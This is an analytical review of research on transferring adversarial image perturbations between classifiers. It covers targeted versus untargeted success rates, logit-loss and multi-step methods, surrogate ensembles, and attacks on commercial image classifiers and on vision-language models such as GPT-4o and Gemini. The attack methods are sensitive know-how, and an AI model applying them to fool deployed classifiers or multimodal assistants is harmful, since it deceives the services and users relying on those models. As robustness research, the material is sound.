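Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured how often errors and chosen classes carried over between five ImageNet networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet). They used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly, and for each photograph they chose by hand a target class far in meaning from the true one.

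Untargeted perturbations computed on a single surrogate network caused errors on a second network for 61% to 95% of the photographs, depending on the pair of networks, and for about 80% on average. Perturbations aimed at a chosen class always produced that class on the surrogate, but did so on the second network for only 0% to 4% of the photographs. Larger perturbations did not raise this rate. Even when success only required the chosen class to be among the second network's top five, the highest rate was 10%.

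Liu and colleagues then computed each perturbation on four of the networks together and tested it on the fifth. The single-surrogate columns below give the best of the four possible surrogates:

| Victim | Error, one surrogate | Error, four surrogates | Chosen class, one surrogate | Chosen class, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
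| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

When the aim was only to cause errors, the root mean square change fell from about 23 levels out of 255 with one surrogate to about 17 with four, even though the errors carried over more often. For chosen classes, the change rose from about 23 to about 30. Larger changes had not improved transfer from a single surrogate, so most of the improvement for chosen classes probably came from the additional networks. Chosen classes carried over most often to the ResNets, perhaps because the four surrogates used against each ResNet included two other ResNets.

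All of these changes are large. An L∞ budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet, allows a root mean square change of at most 16 levels. Perturbations below 2 levels also fooled the surrogate, but they transferred poorly. Gaussian noise caused far fewer errors and never produced the target class, so size alone does not explain the transfer. With 100 photographs, each rate has a margin of error of up to about ±10 percentage points.

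### Eighteen networks, 306 pairs

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* tested transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of its 18 ImageNet networks. Errors again transferred significantly more often than chosen classes, even though a chosen class counted as transferred if it appeared anywhere in the second network's top five predictions.

Errors from a multi-step attack transferred almost 100% of the time within the DenseNet, ResNet and VGG families, but could transfer much less often to other architectures. These figures are for an L∞ budget of 0.3, which would be about 77 of 255 levels if pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, so they are weak evidence about small perturbations. Liu and colleagues had found no consistent advantage within a family. Perturbations computed on ResNet-152 caused errors in GoogLeNet 89% of the time and in ResNet-50 82% of the time.

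Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Perturbations computed on VGG-16 often worked on Inception v2, but those computed on Inception v2 did not work well on VGG-16. The two VGG networks were the best surrogates for both goals. Some of the differences between pairs may come from image size, because the networks take inputs of different dimensions. The researchers found that resizing weakened the perturbations, so they cropped the altered images or added a white border to make them fit.

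Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack transferred worst of the four, which makes sense because its perturbations move the image just across the surrogate's boundary, and the victim's boundary may be slightly farther away. Multi-step untargeted attacks usually transferred better with fewer steps, but attacks aimed at a chosen class needed more steps to transfer well.

### Why the chosen class gets lost

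To cause an error on the victim, a perturbation only has to move the image out of the true class's region. Liu and colleagues mapped these regions for one photograph, on a plane through the image spanned by VGG-16's gradient and a random perpendicular direction. The boundary of the true class was in a similar place for all five networks, so a change that crossed it in one tended to cross it in the others. Farther from the photograph, the networks assigned different classes from one another.

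A second plane followed the direction of a perturbation aimed at a chosen class and computed on every network except ResNet-101. The region classified as the target was in nearly the same place in all five networks, but it was much smaller in ResNet-101. A perturbation can therefore point in roughly the right direction for the attacked network and still miss the target region. These maps cover only two planes around one photograph, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

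The gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, but this does not rule out transfer, because they could still overlap far more than random directions do. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 would therefore be far above chance, even though it would look like zero in most tables.

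A chosen class also carries over less often when it ranks lower on the unaltered image. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) varied this rank in *On Success and Simplicity*. With their best attack, the target transfer rate was 83.8% for the second-ranked class, 75.0% for the 200th and 52.8% for the last. With cross-entropy, the rate fell from 89.9% to 25.1% over the same range. Most untargeted errors produce one of the high-ranked classes, whereas a random target usually ranks much lower.

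### A different loss and more steps

Until then, researchers had usually stopped both untargeted attacks and attacks aimed at a chosen class after 20 steps or fewer. Zhao and colleagues found that transfer levels off quickly for untargeted attacks, but that attacks aimed at a chosen class need many more steps. They also replaced cross-entropy with a simpler loss, −zₜ, which depends only on the target class's logit and falls as that logit rises.

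The reason they give for the change lies in the derivative of each loss with respect to the target's logit:

- cross-entropy, −log pₜ: the derivative is pₜ − 1
- logit loss, −zₜ: the derivative is −1

Once the surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.999, the first derivative has shrunk to −0.001. This doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to fool the surrogate, because he has already succeeded. But a perturbation usually has a weaker effect on the victim, so it helps to keep optimizing the perturbation after the surrogate has changed its answer.

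These are the target transfer rates for 1,000 images at an L∞ budget of 16/255:

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1% | 19.4% | 17.2% | 43.7% |
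| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 11.2% |
| Inception v3 → ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

The two changes work best together. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the new loss alone added 2.4 points and the extra steps alone added 15.7, but the combination added 45.6. All these attacks resized the image at random during the search, and without that step success rates stayed low.

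The shrinking derivative is probably not the whole explanation. The attack normalises each gradient before adding it to a running total, then uses only the signs of the total, so a small gradient moves the image as far as a large one. Rounding errors could still matter when pₜ is extremely close to 1. The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction, because lowering the rival classes' scores reduces cross-entropy too.

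*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) instead examines the margin between the target class's logit and those of the other classes. With cross-entropy, the logits of the target and the competing classes all rose rapidly in the first few steps, after which the margin stopped growing. The paper recommends losses that keep increasing it. But Zhao and colleagues had tried Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is based on that margin, and its perturbations transferred consistently worse than those made with the plain logit loss. A larger margin on the surrogate evidently doesn't guarantee better transfer.

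Refining finished perturbations in a second stage can also make cross-entropy more effective. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), this raised the transfer rate for cross-entropy from 44.9% to 66.3% between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and from 11.3% to 50.3% between DenseNet-121 and VGG-16.

Using several surrogates helped here as well. When some surrogates had architectures similar to the victim's, the average target transfer rate after 100 steps was 88.1% with the logit loss and 87.7% with cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues consider this test too easy to reveal differences between the attacks. When the victim's architecture differed from those of all the surrogates, the logit loss had a much higher transfer rate than cross-entropy.

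The budget matters most with one surrogate. In a separate test with ten target classes, halving the budget to 8/255 cut the rate on DenseNet-121 from 75.9% to 44.5% with one ResNet as the surrogate, but only from 99.4% to 92.6% with four surrogates.

### Both goals in one benchmark

The best recent comparison comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They ran over a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, with 1,000 ImageNet-style images, an L∞ budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the usual surrogate. A few of the attacks appear in both an untargeted and a targeted version. The table shows two of them, BSR and L2T, which both transform the image during the search:

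| Victim | BSR, any error | BSR, chosen class | L2T, any error | L2T, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 96.8% | 27.2% | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| Inception v3 | 90.8% | 15.1% | 90.7% | 79.4% |
| ViT (transformer) | 54.3% | 4.4% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| Swin (transformer) | 84.7% | 29.2% | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| Visformer (mixed design) | 89.3% | 55.8% | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| Adversarially trained network | 44.8% | 0.0% | 48.6% | 0.2% |
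| Diffusion purification | 32.4% | 0.1% | 42.1% | 2.9% |

BSR and L2T cause errors about equally often on most of the undefended networks, but the success rates of their targeted versions differ widely. On VGG-16, the untargeted version of BSR succeeds about 70 percentage points more often than the targeted version, compared with about 15 points for L2T. No single number can therefore describe how much harder it is to transfer a chosen class than an error.

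On Visformer, the targeted version of L2T produced the chosen class more often than the untargeted version caused any error. As in Kurakin and colleagues' comparison, the untargeted search found less effective perturbations. Wang and colleagues ran the untargeted search for 10 steps and the targeted search for 300, which is common practice but prevents a strict comparison of the two goals.

The error rates for the adversarially trained network need a correction as well. Almost every untargeted attack in the benchmark, including very weak ones, scored at least 39% on it. The formula counts every wrong answer on an altered image, including on images the network would have misclassified anyway, so most of that 39% is probably ordinary error. Ordinary error does not inflate the chosen-class rates in this way, and their near-zero values suggest that very little transfers from an undefended ResNet-50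 to this network.

Another attack, OPS, is an exception to this pattern. Its target transfer rate was 45.2% on the adversarially trained network but only 19.7% on undefended VGG-16. No other targeted attack in the benchmark exceeded 0.3% on the adversarially trained network. A possible explanation is that some of the OPS figures count errors of any kind, since the paper's formula for success covers only misclassification. The OPS figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

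The benchmark also suggests that combining similar surrogates is not enough to force a chosen class on a model that works differently. A plain combination of four convolutional networks caused errors on 65.3% of images for Swin and 32.2% for ViT, but produced the chosen class on only 0.9% and 0.0%. A method that samples many variants of the surrogate produced the chosen class on 52.3% and 14.8%.

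### Commercial image classifiers

Commercial services don't use ImageNet's list of classes, so researchers have to decide which labels count as equivalent. Liu and colleagues submitted altered photographs to Clarifai, a company that sells image classification, and judged the returned labels themselves. They had used four networks to alter 100 of the photographs toward a chosen class. Of these, 76% received labels unrelated to the true class and 18% received labels close to the target. When they used only VGG-16 to compute the alterations, the figures were 57% and 2%.

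Zhao and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision with perturbed versions of 100 images that it had originally labelled correctly. It returns up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. An untargeted attack succeeded if the true class was missing from the whole list, and a targeted attack succeeded if the target appeared anywhere on it. The logit loss again helped only with the chosen class. The targeted success rate was 18% with the logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy, while the untargeted rate was 51% with both.

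Under this scoring, a list that contains both "horse" and "truck" counts as a targeted success but not an untargeted one. Targeted successes are therefore no longer a subset of errors, and the gap between the two transfer rates probably looks smaller than it would on a classifier that gives one answer.

### Models that describe images in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in free text. An attacker might want such a model to describe a photograph of a dog as if it showed a concert. Because the model doesn't choose from a list of classes and no single caption is correct, evaluators usually score success in one of two ways.

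In keyword matching, evaluators list words that describe the target image and count how many appear in the model's answer. Suppose the keywords are "guitar", "singer", "stage" and "crowd", and the model answers "a man holding a guitar in a field". The answer contains one of the four keywords, so it counts as a success if the threshold is a quarter but not if it is a half. In judged similarity, another language model scores how similar the answer is to a description of the target image, and evaluators count scores above a threshold as successes.

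*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) uses both. It reports success rates of over 90% on three commercial OpenAI models, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Its comparison of two kinds of surrogate ensemble includes these results for one of them:

| Model | Keywords, loosest level | Keywords, middle level | Keywords, strictest level | Judged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 43% | 14% | 85% |
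| Gemini 2.0 | 65% | 46% | 5% | 76% |

The same GPT-4o answers give a success rate of 85% or 14%, depending on how strictly a match is defined. Most of the answers evidently matched the target image in some respect, but few contained every keyword. Google's Gemini 2.0 gave similar results, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 reached only 23% at the loosest keyword level. All of these models now have successors, and these rates don't show how well the same images would work on them.

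A strict match may be rare partly because the target is so specific. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) proposes that, in speech recognition, more precise target outputs transfer less often. A CIFAR-10 attacker chooses from 10 labels, while there are about 10²⁶ possible sequences of five English words.

None of these rates can be compared directly with a misclassification rate, even when both are percentages. A classifier's answer either matches a label or does not, but a caption can be partly right, and it can mention both the dog and the concert. Some captions will also match the target by chance, for example if both images show people outdoors. An evaluator can measure how often this happens by scoring the captions of unaltered images against the same targets. Two caption studies are also comparable only if they use the same perturbation budget, images, question, judge and threshold.

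### What transfer says about shared features

If a perturbation makes a second, separately trained network output the chosen class, the two networks must respond to something in common. Zhao and colleagues let perturbations grow without limit, starting from random noise, and the resulting images showed recognisable traces of the chosen class. They conclude that chosen classes transfer through robust features, which people also recognise, while non-robust features are enough to transfer an error.

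There is little evidence for this division. A perturbation with no size limit can contain visible shapes, while one limited to 16/255 may have to work some other way. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues also showed that new networks can learn a target class from small perturbations in which people see nothing of that class. Networks can therefore share non-robust features of the target too, even if these features are not always strong enough to determine the second network's output.

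A low transfer rate is poor evidence that two networks have little in common. The target transfer rate between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 rose from 26.9% to 72.5% although neither network changed. A high rate is better evidence that two networks share something, but what they share may not be a real feature of the class. Two networks trained on the same photographs could share a flaw, for instance because both fitted the same wrong labels.

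Success rates also vary widely between target classes, which an average across classes doesn't show. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested universal perturbations on seven networks for CIFAR-100. Perturbations targeting "bicycle" succeeded 93.6% of the time on average, and those targeting "road" 40.5%. The rate for "road" was 14.6% on a ResNet and 93.1% on a ViT, so the difficulty depended on the combination of target class and network attacked. The paper suggests that classifiers recognise some classes by features such as colour, which a small perturbation can hardly imitate.

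Transfer rates also vary between images. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports a mean expected targeted transfer rate of 0.02, with no source image above 0.6. Even for errors of any kind, very few images reached 0.8. The paper concludes that it is difficult to predict whether a particular adversarial example will transfer.

The choice of test images also affects the transfer rate. Liu and colleagues used photographs that every network classified correctly. Such photographs are probably clearer than average and farther from the decision boundaries, which would lower the rate. Counting only perturbations that succeeded on the surrogate tends to raise it. The best surrogate also differs between studies. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found VGG-16 to be among the best, while Zhao and colleagues found it to be among the worst. They attribute the better transfer from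 ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 to skip connections, which let signals bypass layers.

Average transfer rates understate what an attacker can do if they can submit several versions of an image, each computed on a different surrogate, because only one version needs to work.
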